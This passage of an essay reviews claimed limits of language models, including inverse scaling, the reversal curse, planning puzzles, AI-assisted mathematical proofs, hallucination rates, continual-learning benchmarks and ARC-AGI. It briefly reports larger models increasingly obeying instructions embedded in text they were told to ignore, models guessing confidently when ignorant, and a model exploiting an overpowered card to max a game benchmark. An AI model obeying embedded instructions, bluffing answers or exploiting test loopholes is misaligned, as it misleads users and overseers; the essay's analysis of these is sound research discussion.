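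GPT-4's results were also mixed, and a trend across five orders of magnitude predicted them poorly. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and did well on one of the four tasks on which performance had still been declining with scale in PaLM. But on Memo Trap it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

An improving trend can also reverse. Another winning task required models to copy or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. Models improved at this up to about 10^21 operations and then got worse, probably because they had become better at following instructions, including the ones they were supposed to ignore.

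### The reversal curse

A model that has learned "A is B" in training often cannot answer questions that start from B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. They also trained models on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a model asked who directed the film was no more likely to produce her name than a random one.

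*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) stresses that the test makes sense only for relations that have a valid inverse. "A beagle is a dog" doesn't imply that a dog is a beagle, so a model that reversed every sentence would make new mistakes.

The reversal curse has a fairly clear mechanism, unlike most claimed limits of language models. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training on the forward facts fills one block of a weight matrix but leaves another at zero. Reversed questions depend on that second block, so the right answer gets no advantage over the wrong ones.

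Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, say that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may appear in only one order. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved answers to reversed questions.

Changing the prediction task helps too. On one reversal test, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% for GLM, which was trained to fill in blanks, and 0% for Llama, which was trained to predict the next token. But *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) suggests that even then the model stores the two directions as separate entries rather than as a single fact it can use both ways.

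So the reversal curse still occurs where a standard model was trained on a fact stated in only one direction. It matters less in practice, because a model can usually reverse a sentence in its context window, and an agent can search for the answer. It also doesn't grow as the frame problem did, since training in both directions only doubles the text, however many facts there are.

### Arithmetic, planning and Apple's puzzles

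Many critics thought that models would fail whenever an answer required several steps. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and argued that such models match patterns from training instead of carrying out a procedure. A model that can run Python now does these multiplications reliably. Even without Python, reasoning models do much better than GPT-4 did, because they write out the steps.

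In January 2025, just as reasoning models were spreading, *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (Matarazzo and Torlone, 2025) reported that small models usually struggled with multi-step problems, and that writing out intermediate steps helped mainly above 60 billion parameters and more clearly above 100 billion. It also mentioned newer studies in which size was not decisive. Those studies were right, since models with a few billion parameters can now solve the school word problems that researchers had used to find the threshold.

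For planning, the survey discusses "LLM-modulo" frameworks, which combine a language model with external systems. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati proposed them because he believed that language models could not plan on their own. His group's benchmark, PlanBench, includes block-stacking puzzles and a "mystery" version that gives the actions meaningless names, making it hard to succeed by recalling familiar text. In 2024 no ordinary language model the group tested reached 5% on the mystery version. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved about 53% of the mystery puzzles and about 98% of the standard ones. But it solved only about a quarter of the standard puzzles that needed 20 or more steps.

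*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by researchers at Apple, focused on how models handle longer problems. It tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made steadily larger, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size, even when the prompt contained the method.

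The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n disks has 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would write out all 1,023 without a mistake only about 36% of the time. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply to Apple's paper, added that the longest solutions exceeded the models' output limits and that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Models could also write a short program that printed the moves.

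Apple had found a real weakness, because an ordinary computer program can easily follow a given procedure a thousand times. But the weakness is easy to fix, since a model can write and run such a program.

### Original mathematics

A bolder claim is that models can only recombine what people already know. Sutton made a version of it in June 2026, when he said that generative AI cannot make real discoveries. He proposed no test, but famous open problems in mathematics provide one, and in that field his claim was already out of date. In May, according to The Decoder, an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

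More results followed within months:

- By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is very quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.
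- In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.
- On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. It also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions.
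- On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. The paper constructs an operator that doesn't.

These results refute the claim that models cannot contribute original mathematics, though how much the models did alone varies. Marcus's objection that an exceptional mathematician guided the work applies to the Riemann hypothesis, although Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The objection is weaker for the invariant subspace problem. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument there and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it.

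The Yang–Mills proof drew on a good deal of earlier human work. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, the outside experts who accepted the proof, complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that OpenAI had not credited that work properly. But human mathematicians also build on earlier work. A stronger remaining doubt is whether models can choose which questions are worth asking, because the problems on this list were famous long before any model worked on them.

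### Guessing when ignorant

Some old criticisms still hold. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a commenter who appears to be Marcus says his main claim in 2022 was that "pure scaling of training data" would not solve reasoning or hallucinations, which are confident false statements. He has been right about hallucinations so far.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the factual questions a model failed to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. This hallucination rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in November 2026. In late October it was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

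The rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model got right. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and 59% of the rest wrongly makes about 6 errors per 100 questions. A model that answers 40% correctly and 11% of the rest wrongly makes nearly 7.

A change in scoring could reduce guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nothing, a model trained on these scores should always guess. If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 75% for a penalty of three. The model would still have to judge its own chances well. But leading models already differ by more than a factor of ten, so constant guessing looks more like a trade-off that some developers have handled better than others, rather than an unavoidable result of how language models work.

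### What removed the limits

| Claimed limit | Outcome by December 2026 | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus's everyday prompts (2020) | Overcome | Larger models and further training; perhaps some training on the examples |
| LeCun's pushed table (about 2021) | Overcome | Larger models and further training |
| Inverse scaling (2022) | Six of eleven trends reversed within a year, others later | Larger models, worked examples |
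| Reversal curse (2023) | Persists in standard training | Search and context avoid it |
| Multiplication (2023) | Overcome | Tools, reasoning training |
| Planning with blocks (2024) | Largely overcome for short plans | Reasoning training |
| Apple's puzzles (2025) | Overcome where models can run code | Tools |
| Original mathematics | Overcome | Probably reasoning training, with proof checkers |
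| Guessing | Persists, but varies greatly | Probably differences in training |

Size alone explains only some of these changes. PaLM is the clearest case in which size made a difference, because Wei and colleagues gave identical prompts to models of different sizes from that family. The GPT-3 version that Alexander tested differed from GPT-2 in more than size, since OpenAI had also trained it to follow instructions.

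Training on the test is the hardest cause to rule out. Marcus's prompts have been on the web since 2020, so newer models have very likely seen them along with the right answers. Success on his original sentences is now weak evidence, and success on new questions of the same kind is much better. Researchers paraphrased the Winograd sentences for the same reason.

### What the record can and cannot prove

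The list consists mostly of short questions with definite answers, because those are easy to publish and check, so it is not a fair sample of everything critics have said. Nobody has scored LeCun's remark about the house cat, because he never said what a machine would have to do to match one. If vague claims like his are right more often than precise ones, the list will make critics look less accurate than they are.

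A bet can make a vague claim precise. Alexander's 2022 post described a bet with a reader named Vitor, who believed that image generators lacked a real model of the world. They agreed on five prompts, such as a fox wearing lipstick in the arms of an astronaut, with ten attempts at each. Alexander would win if an image model got at least three prompts exactly right by June 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, he declared victory after three months, but outside judges gave the images one out of five. A model got two right in January 2024, and ChatGPT's image generator got all five in 2025. Without agreed terms and a judge, Alexander would have counted a failure as a success, so vague claims can also make optimists appear right when they are wrong.

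Critics sometimes restate a claim after it fails. In 2022 Marcus wrote that a big transformer alone would not produce a theory of the world. The later claim about "pure scaling" is narrower, because almost nobody now trains a model by scaling alone. Marcus deserves some credit, since he had called for different approaches and developers did change their methods. But they mostly kept the transformer and added reinforcement learning and tools, whereas he had suggested in his original article that the whole approach was failing.

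Optimists do this too. Alexander had predicted that a larger but "basically no different" image model would solve the problem. OpenAI describes the generator that won his bet as autoregressive, meaning it builds an image piece by piece. DALL-E, by contrast, was a diffusion model, which starts from noise and gradually removes it.

Some critics say in advance that passing the test won't change their minds. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters...*, the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that larger models would avoid the blunders of earlier ones, but added that even if they did, this would not show that they were approaching general intelligence. Saying this beforehand is more honest than changing the standard later, but it means that the blunders were never his real evidence. He also noted that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show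 off what it could do. Language models now do both routinely, which seems to count against him more than the answer to any trick question would.

The record refutes the common inference from "this model fails at X" to "models of this kind cannot do X". Something beyond scale may still have been necessary, since models overcame most of the limits after developers had changed the training or added tools. Models may also still lack some capacity, because a system could pass every test on the list and be unable to learn a job.

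If the next claimed limit is a short puzzle with a checkable answer, like the ones models have already solved, they will probably solve it within about three years, and perhaps much sooner. There is reason to expect a limit to last longer if the claim explains what causes it. The reversal curse followed from how models learned facts, and it has persisted through a large increase in scale, although this is only one case.

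The record of past claims is little help in judging a claim such as "no model can hold an accounting job for a year", because it includes no task that long or that hard to score.

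## Learning on the job

An accountant who has spent a year at a firm knows which supplier sends every invoice twice and which manager never answers email. To learn such things, a model would need continual learning, the ability to improve through use without forgetting. Researchers have only recently begun to measure this in language models, mostly over dozens of tasks or a few days of work.

The problem is much older than language models. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews its classic form, in which a network learns a series of tasks one after another. The network should keep its total error low on all the tasks so far, even though it has little or no access to data from earlier tasks while it trains on the latest one. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, which happens because the network uses the same weights for many tasks.

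Preventing this involves a trade-off between stability (keeping old knowledge) and plasticity (acquiring new knowledge). A network that never changes its weights is perfectly stable but learns nothing. One well-known method, elastic weight consolidation, looks for a compromise by training the network to minimise

error on the new task + λ Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value that weight i had after the earlier tasks, and Fᵢ estimates how much those tasks depended on that weight. The second term penalises changes to important weights. Raising λ protects old skills but makes new ones harder to learn.

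The trade-off also exists when the weights stay fixed. An agent that relies too much on its old notes will miss changes, and one that rewrites them after every surprise will lose correct lessons.

### Keeping experience in the context window

The simplest approach is to leave everything the model has seen in its context window. The model can then use a correction immediately, no details are lost in summarizing, and a mistake does no permanent damage. But the window is limited, and long histories take a lot of computation, since standard attention needs roughly four times as much to read twice the text. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a forum post, compares the loss of everything at the end of a conversation to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form new ones.

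Within a single long job, this kind of learning works quite well. For *EdgeBench* (2026), researchers at ByteDance gave five models at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, such as building machine-checked proofs or modifying large programs. Human experts had needed 57 hours per task on average. The agents could test their own work and submit it to a hidden grader for feedback. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score an agent had reached after t hours closely followed the curve

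S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β is how abruptly the progress comes. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours to within about one point out of 100.

The best score so far can never fall, and it would rise even for an agent that kept guessing at random, so a rising curve doesn't prove that the agents learned anything. Stronger evidence is that one continuous run did better than independent restarts, so the agents must have used some of what they had found out. The ByteDance team estimates that learning speed has doubled about every three months in models released since September 2025. But this is learning within one task, and an accountant also has to use what they learned from one set of accounts to do the next one better.

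### Writing experience down

Notes, reusable instructions and database entries remain after a conversation ends, and people can read and correct them. The agent has to choose what to write down, find it later, and notice when an entry is out of date.

A model that relies on its own notes can lose much of what it has learned. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 98.6%, at about two thirds of the cost, when the software preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed older parts of the conversation. The set-ups differ in two ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of notes, but Astra evidently left a lot of useful information out of them.

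A record can also preserve a mistake. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.7 passed the first level of a game by luck, with a wrong idea of how the game worked. It took that idea into the second level and never recovered.

OpenAI has added an experimental option to its coding tool, Codex, that lets Astra search earlier messages and tool outputs for details missing from its notes. This reduces the need to write down everything that might matter. But Astra still has to recognise that there is something to look for, which was Fodor's point about search engines.

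### Changing the weights

The remaining option is to keep training the model. The new knowledge takes up no space in the context window, and might include skills that nobody can put into words. Patel thinks notes are not enough because they can't capture such skills. But further training can make a model forget what it learned before. Hou and colleagues describe experiments in which models with 1 to 7 billion parameters lost subject knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension over successive rounds of training. The larger models in that range lost more. Training on new tasks can also weaken a model's safety training.

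Some of this damage is less serious than it looks. Hou and colleagues cite evidence that a model sometimes keeps the knowledge but stops applying it to the task, and that freezing the lowest layers of the network largely prevents this. Models also tend to forget less when they train on their own attempts than on text from elsewhere, because their own attempts change their existing behaviour less.

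Researchers are trying several ways to make weight changes safer or faster:

- Sparse updates change only a small part of the network. In one version, the network has a large number of memory slots, and training changes only the few that the new material uses. This overwrites less, but it also limits how broadly the model can change.
- In self-distillation, a model teaches itself. One copy sees worked examples in its context window, and another copy learns to give similar answers without them. This can turn temporary in-context learning into something lasting, but the teacher can only pass on what it can already do with the examples in view.
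- Doc-to-LoRA uses a second network that reads a document and produces a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights for the main model. It takes in a new document quickly because it needs no new training run. Absorbing a document is still a long way from acquiring a skill through practice.
- Test-time training adjusts some weights while the model is reading. In Google's Titans design, surprising input causes a larger change to a memory module, and old content gradually fades.
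- Nested Learning, from the same team as Titans, updates different parts of a network at different speeds, so that fast parts pick up new material and slow parts preserve what lasts. In one experiment, a model learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with very little written material. Ordinary in-context learning lost much of the first language when the second arrived, but a version with three speeds lost almost nothing.

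The last two are promising but small in scale. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, the largest Titans experiment used 760 million parameters, and the largest model trained from scratch on the Nested Learning design, called Hope, had 1.3 billion. Another obstacle noted in the post is that companies run chatbots cheaply by processing many users' requests together with one set of weights, which doesn't work if every user has a different set. A company might still pay for weights trained on its own documents and code, since a single senior engineer can cost over $200,000 a year.

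### Continual Learning Bench

Most benchmarks cannot detect continual learning, because the model starts afresh on every question. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built one in which earlier questions should help with later ones. It has 301 problems in six sequences:

- 40 questions about an unfamiliar database
- 19 bug reports from two Python projects
- 90 scans of a radio band in which some transmitters fall silent for long periods
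- 20 rounds of survival estimates for a fictional disease, based on five studies with different biases
- 120 hands of poker against opponents with fixed weaknesses
- 12 yearly sales forecasts for a furniture retailer, with data from only one of its three stores at a time

Two or three experts in each field checked whether the work was realistic and whether experience ought to help.

The database contains Amazon product reviews under obscure column names. Prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. For each question, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries. A correct answer after q queries earns 1 − q/15 points, and a wrong answer earns nothing. An agent that remembers the layout needs fewer queries on later questions.

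After question 20, the database changes. Electronics gets a new price column with updated prices, but the old one stays. The dates in one table become separate years and months, and another table becomes obsolete. Much of what the agent has learned is still true, but it has to work out which parts are not. Asawa and colleagues write that the agent must detect this migration itself. But in a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Asawa said that they tell the model about it, which would make the test easier. Even so, models often stuck to early mistaken beliefs after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

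To separate learning from general ability, the researchers run each system twice, once with its history and once with a reset before every problem. They then calculate

normalised gain = (reward with history − reward without history) / (maximum reward − reward without history)

Suppose a system averages 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1.0. Its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 0.25, so experience produced a quarter of the theoretically possible improvement. On the database task, if every answer were correct, the system would use 9 queries per question without its history and 6.75 with it.

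These are the average gains over the six sequences, in per cent:

| Model | Full history in context | Notepad | Mem0 | ACE | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 18.2 | – | – | 23.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 7.8 | 20.2 | 8.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 9.4 | – | – | – |

In the notepad systems, the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten that seem most relevant, while ACE maintains a playbook that it updates after each problem. The coding agents are Claude Code and Codex, which condense a long conversation as it grows.

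The best system kept its whole history in the context window. With GPT-5.4, this also worked much better than the notepad or ACE, and ACE cost more than three times as much to run. The evidence only partly supports Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems. Mem0 did just as well with GPT-5.4, and the notepad did slightly better with Gemini 3.1 Pro, though within the margin of error. Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *Continual Learning Bench*, gives somewhat different figures and puts Mem0 ahead of plain context with GPT-5.4, at 22.4% against 18.9%. The sequences are also fairly short, which favours keeping the whole history.

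The 25.4% gain can't yet be compared with how well a person learns, because there are no human scores, although Snorkel is helping to collect some. The maximum also can't realistically be reached on some tasks. For example, the agent would have to answer every question on the database task without a single query, and its forecasts on the sales task would have to contain no errors.

More capable models did not necessarily learn more. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained clearly less than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, and Opus 4.7 gained less than Sonnet 4.6, though that second difference could be due to chance. The top system learned well on the sales and radio tasks but hardly at all on poker, the disease studies or the software bugs. The software result is the most surprising, since these models are best at coding.

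In the talk, Asawa described two typical failures. In one, an agent's forecast for bed frames was too high, so it lowered the figure. When the new figure proved too low, it went back to the first one instead of trying something in between. This is much like Sutskever's example of the model that alternates between two bugs. In the other, an agent working on the disease studies came across patient groups that looked slightly unfamiliar and wrongly decided that they came from a different study and didn't apply.

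The researchers also measured stability as the gain on the first problem after a change, and plasticity as the gain on the problems that followed. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability, so nearly all of its gain came from experience since the latest change. Asawa suggests that an agent may be too confident in what it has already written down to revise it.

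None of the systems changed its weights. Asawa expects methods that update weights to work best in the long run, and would train models from scratch to be good learners before teaching them much about the world. But he thinks memory and context still have one or two years of easy improvements left, so the 2026 scores are a poor guide to what models with fixed weights can achieve.

### Newer models

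In late November, the public leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems, so it doesn't show whether the models released since then learn better. The nearest substitute is Epoch AI's test with Earthborne Rangers, a complicated and fairly obscure board game. The test uses part of the game, which takes an experienced person two to four hours to play through. The agent plays repeatedly, keeps notes, and tries to achieve as many of 21 objectives as it can in its last few games.

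In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found that AI agents did not improve over as many as 30 playthroughs. The main problem was fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none are left. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and a random player loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and didn't get better at avoiding fatigue. The agents also tried few different decks, although they were free to experiment in most of the games. Even with a strategy guide, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so poor notes were not the whole problem. A more detailed guide later helped more.

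Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures learning by comparing an agent's best score in the last two of ten games with its best score when it plays only two games. In July, the difference was around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 5 more objectives with the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models achieved 2 to 3 more. Epoch AI also observed that more capable models took better notes.

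High scores in this game don't always indicate learning. Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it lets players skip much of the strategy that the test is meant to measure.

The October figures are the best evidence that ordinary progress is narrowing the gap, because the agents could improve only through their notes and context window. The figures come from one game and few runs, though. Epoch AI dropped its runs of 18 games in September because the extra practice made little difference compared with 10 games. An outside audit in July found that the agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded many irrelevant anecdotes. The auditors also thought that the set-up held the models back, for instance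 by condensing their context without warning.

### When notes are not enough

If better notes can close the gap, models may not need to update their weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compares eight methods and finds that the need for weight updates depends on what is changing.

In one experiment, a model learned to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, then biology. With GEPA, a method that improves only the instructions in the prompt, the model learned finance very quickly but lost almost all of that progress during the biology stage. Only self-distillation left the model at or above its starting level on all three tasks.

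The ranking was different for facts that changed. The researchers tested the model on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and on facts that had not. They call this "the LLM analogue of the frame problem", because the model has to identify which beliefs are out of date and leave the rest alone. GEPA learned the most new facts but damaged some of the old ones. Self-distillation did worse, and its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning was the only weight-changing method that learned new facts without a matching loss of old ones.

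But reinforcement learning did badly on a third problem, predicting from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise or fall. The signal in any one report is very weak, so training often rewarded the wrong lesson. Self-distillation did better, with about 62% accuracy on future years, where chance would give 50%.

These results are a poor guide to which method is best in general. All three experiments used the same 8-billion-parameter model with its reasoning mode turned off. The researchers also modified self-distillation so that the teacher was the model from the previous stage. This pulls the new model back towards the old facts, which may be part of why it was so bad at replacing them. The test-time training method they chose resets after every input, so it could not have accumulated anything. But the experiments show that a method can be good at keeping skills and bad at updating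 facts, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* also finds failures in both kinds of system, those that look things up and those that train on new material. Its benchmark, ImprintBench, covers news, changes to software interfaces, and the changing history of an individual user. It tests six abilities:

- acquiring a new fact
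- replacing an outdated one
- understanding indirect references to it
- combining it with older knowledge
- bringing it up when it is only implicitly relevant
- recognising what one doesn't know

The fifth ability raises the problem of relevance again. Suppose a user mentions a peanut allergy in March and asks for a Thai recipe in June. A search of the notes for "Thai recipe" may not find the allergy, and the user has given no other clue that it matters.

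### Comparison with the frame problem

Continual learning clearly meets the second test for an obstacle like the frame problem, which is that current demonstrations hide it. A model can do very well on a thousand separate questions without learning anything from one that helps it with the next. In July, Epoch AI found that newer models scored higher at Earthborne Rangers than models from a year earlier, but only because they started out better.

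It is less certain that optimists underrate the problem. Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, and with less than a month of the year left, the published results fall well short of one. But they have improved faster than anyone would have expected from the July results, and companies are working hard on the problem. McCarthy's "easily" was a much worse misjudgement than Douglas's prediction.

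There is good theoretical reason to expect the difficulty to grow as the domain widens. Suppose an agent has N notes and its workplace goes through M changes. Any change could make any note wrong, so there are MN pairs to consider, though in most of them the note is unaffected. With 1,000 notes and 100 changes, that is 100,000 pairs. The number of frame axioms grows in almost the same way. A good search will find the notes that mention what changed, but may miss others that depend on it indirectly. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly performance declines, because the sequences in Continual Learning Bench are too short and contain only a few changes each.

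The evidence has changed most on the fourth test, which is whether only a change of method removes the obstacle. Agents went from no measurable learning to a modest amount in about three months, without any change to their weights between games. This counts against the view that fixed weights rule out learning on the job. It is much weaker evidence about skills that take months to acquire. No one has seriously tested either notes or weight changes for those skills at the scale of the leading models.

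A better test would give agents and people new to the job the same sequence of about 1,000 tasks from one workplace, with several unannounced changes. The gap would be closing if agents kept improving after the first few dozen tasks, at roughly the rate people do, and if they revised the knowledge affected by each change without damaging the rest. Each new model would also have to gain more from its history than the last, not just start from a higher score. Giving the same tasks to agents that change their weights would help show whether Patel is right about notes.

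## Learning from few examples

Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. It overlaps with continual learning, but an agent could remember everything that ever happened to it and still need a thousand cases to learn what a new accountant picks up from three. People who say that AI learns very slowly and people who say that it learns very fast are often talking about different quantities:

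- the text a model needs in pretraining
- the attempts it needs in reinforcement learning
- the examples it needs in its context window, once its weights are fixed

A model can need far more data for one kind of learning than for another. GPT-3 needed hundreds of billions of tokens in pretraining but could then learn a simple new task in context from a handful of examples.

### Words heard and tokens read

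An adolescent has heard roughly 100 million words. Developers now train leading models on 10 trillion tokens or more, and Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama 3 in 2024. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so 10 trillion tokens is roughly 75,000 times as many words as an adolescent has heard.

The comparison is unfair to the models in one way, because they learn far more subjects than any adolescent does, including dozens of languages, tax law, organic chemistry and a great deal of programming. But if the 10 trillion tokens were spread evenly over 1,000 subjects, each subject would still get 10 billion, about 100 times what the adolescent has heard about everything. So breadth could account for much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

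People also see and touch things. Yann LeCun has estimated in talks that a four-year-old has taken in around 10^14 bytes through the eyes, at least as much as the text used to train a large model. Counted this way, the child has no advantage in sample efficiency, but the count greatly overstates how much there is to learn, because most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before. Children who are blind from birth learn to talk from about as many words as other children. Sight therefore can't be the main reason people need so little language, though it may well explain how they learn about objects and space.

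Another possible explanation is evolution. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit into 750 megabytes, and most of it has nothing to do with the brain. That is too little to store a large stock of facts but plenty to specify a good learner. This explanation doesn't make the gap any smaller. If evolution found a better way to learn, that is the kind of ingredient the critics think is missing. Sutskever points out that people also learn mathematics quickly, which suggests that this ability isn't limited to ancient skills.

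### Training on a child's share of text

The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, tests how much of the gap comes from the way developers usually train models. Contestants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version, and much of the text is speech or simple writing of the kind children encounter. The organisers then test the models on grammar, understanding of short texts and similar abilities.

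*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023) reports that the winning models, which used a modified network design, outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many contestants instead tried to imitate childhood learning by putting easy text before hard text, but this mostly failed.

In the 2024 round, the best entry combined two training methods, predicting the next token and filling in blanks. The organisers also offered a version with images, but no entry there beat their baseline systems. This result counts slightly against the idea that sight makes language easy to learn, although captioned pictures are a poor substitute for what a child experiences. Scores also rose strongly with the amount of computation, so contestants could partly make up for scarce text by using more computation to train on it.

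For basic grammar, then, the true gap is much smaller than 100,000 to one. But BabyLM's tests were chosen to suit small models. In a typical grammar question, the model picks which of two nearly identical sentences is acceptable, and it can be very good at this without being able to plan a trip or follow an argument. The results are therefore little evidence that 100 million words would be enough for a model to acquire an adolescent's knowledge and reasoning.

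### How little one attempt teaches

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has a different weakness. If a checker reports only success or failure, a single attempt can yield at most one bit of information. For a model that succeeds with probability p, the average yield in bits is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If a model has probability p of succeeding at a task, learning whether an attempt succeeded gives it an average of 1 bit of information when p is one half. When p is one in a thousand, the average is about 0.01 bits, because the model nearly always learns only that it has failed again. The attempt may have taken 20,000 tokens. In pretraining, a single token to which the model had given a probability of one half yields one bit, so 20,000 tokens of fairly predictable text yield something like 20,000 bits.

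Knowing whether a proof works is probably more useful than knowing the next word on a web page, but that single bit does not show which of the 20,000 tokens made the proof succeed or fail. A student whose proof fails, by contrast, can often find the line where the argument went wrong.

Learners of this kind have needed enormous amounts of practice. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, began by imitating human games. It then played against itself for the equivalent of tens of thousands of years before it reached the top league in 2019. A 35-year-old who had played for 16 hours a day since birth would have had about 23 years of practice.

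Developers of language models have ways to reduce the waste. A pretrained model sometimes succeeds from the start, so training has successes to reinforce. Developers can also pick problems that the model solves about half the time, where each attempt provides the most information, or check parts of an answer separately. These methods help little with a task that takes a month and is graded only once, at the end.

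### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much experience it had. Under this definition, a program that beats every chess player after millions of games is highly skilled, but that skill alone doesn't show that it is very intelligent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, similarly defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

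Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. A few pairs of grids show a rule, such as "fill in every closed shape", and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help. According to Chollet's summary, quoted in Willison (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Then OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on the public practice puzzles.

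ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about 300 seconds instead of 30. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest scored 24% on the hidden puzzles. The best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified by then, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. A year later, a system by Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% on the hidden puzzles and won the first Grand Prize, according to *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026).

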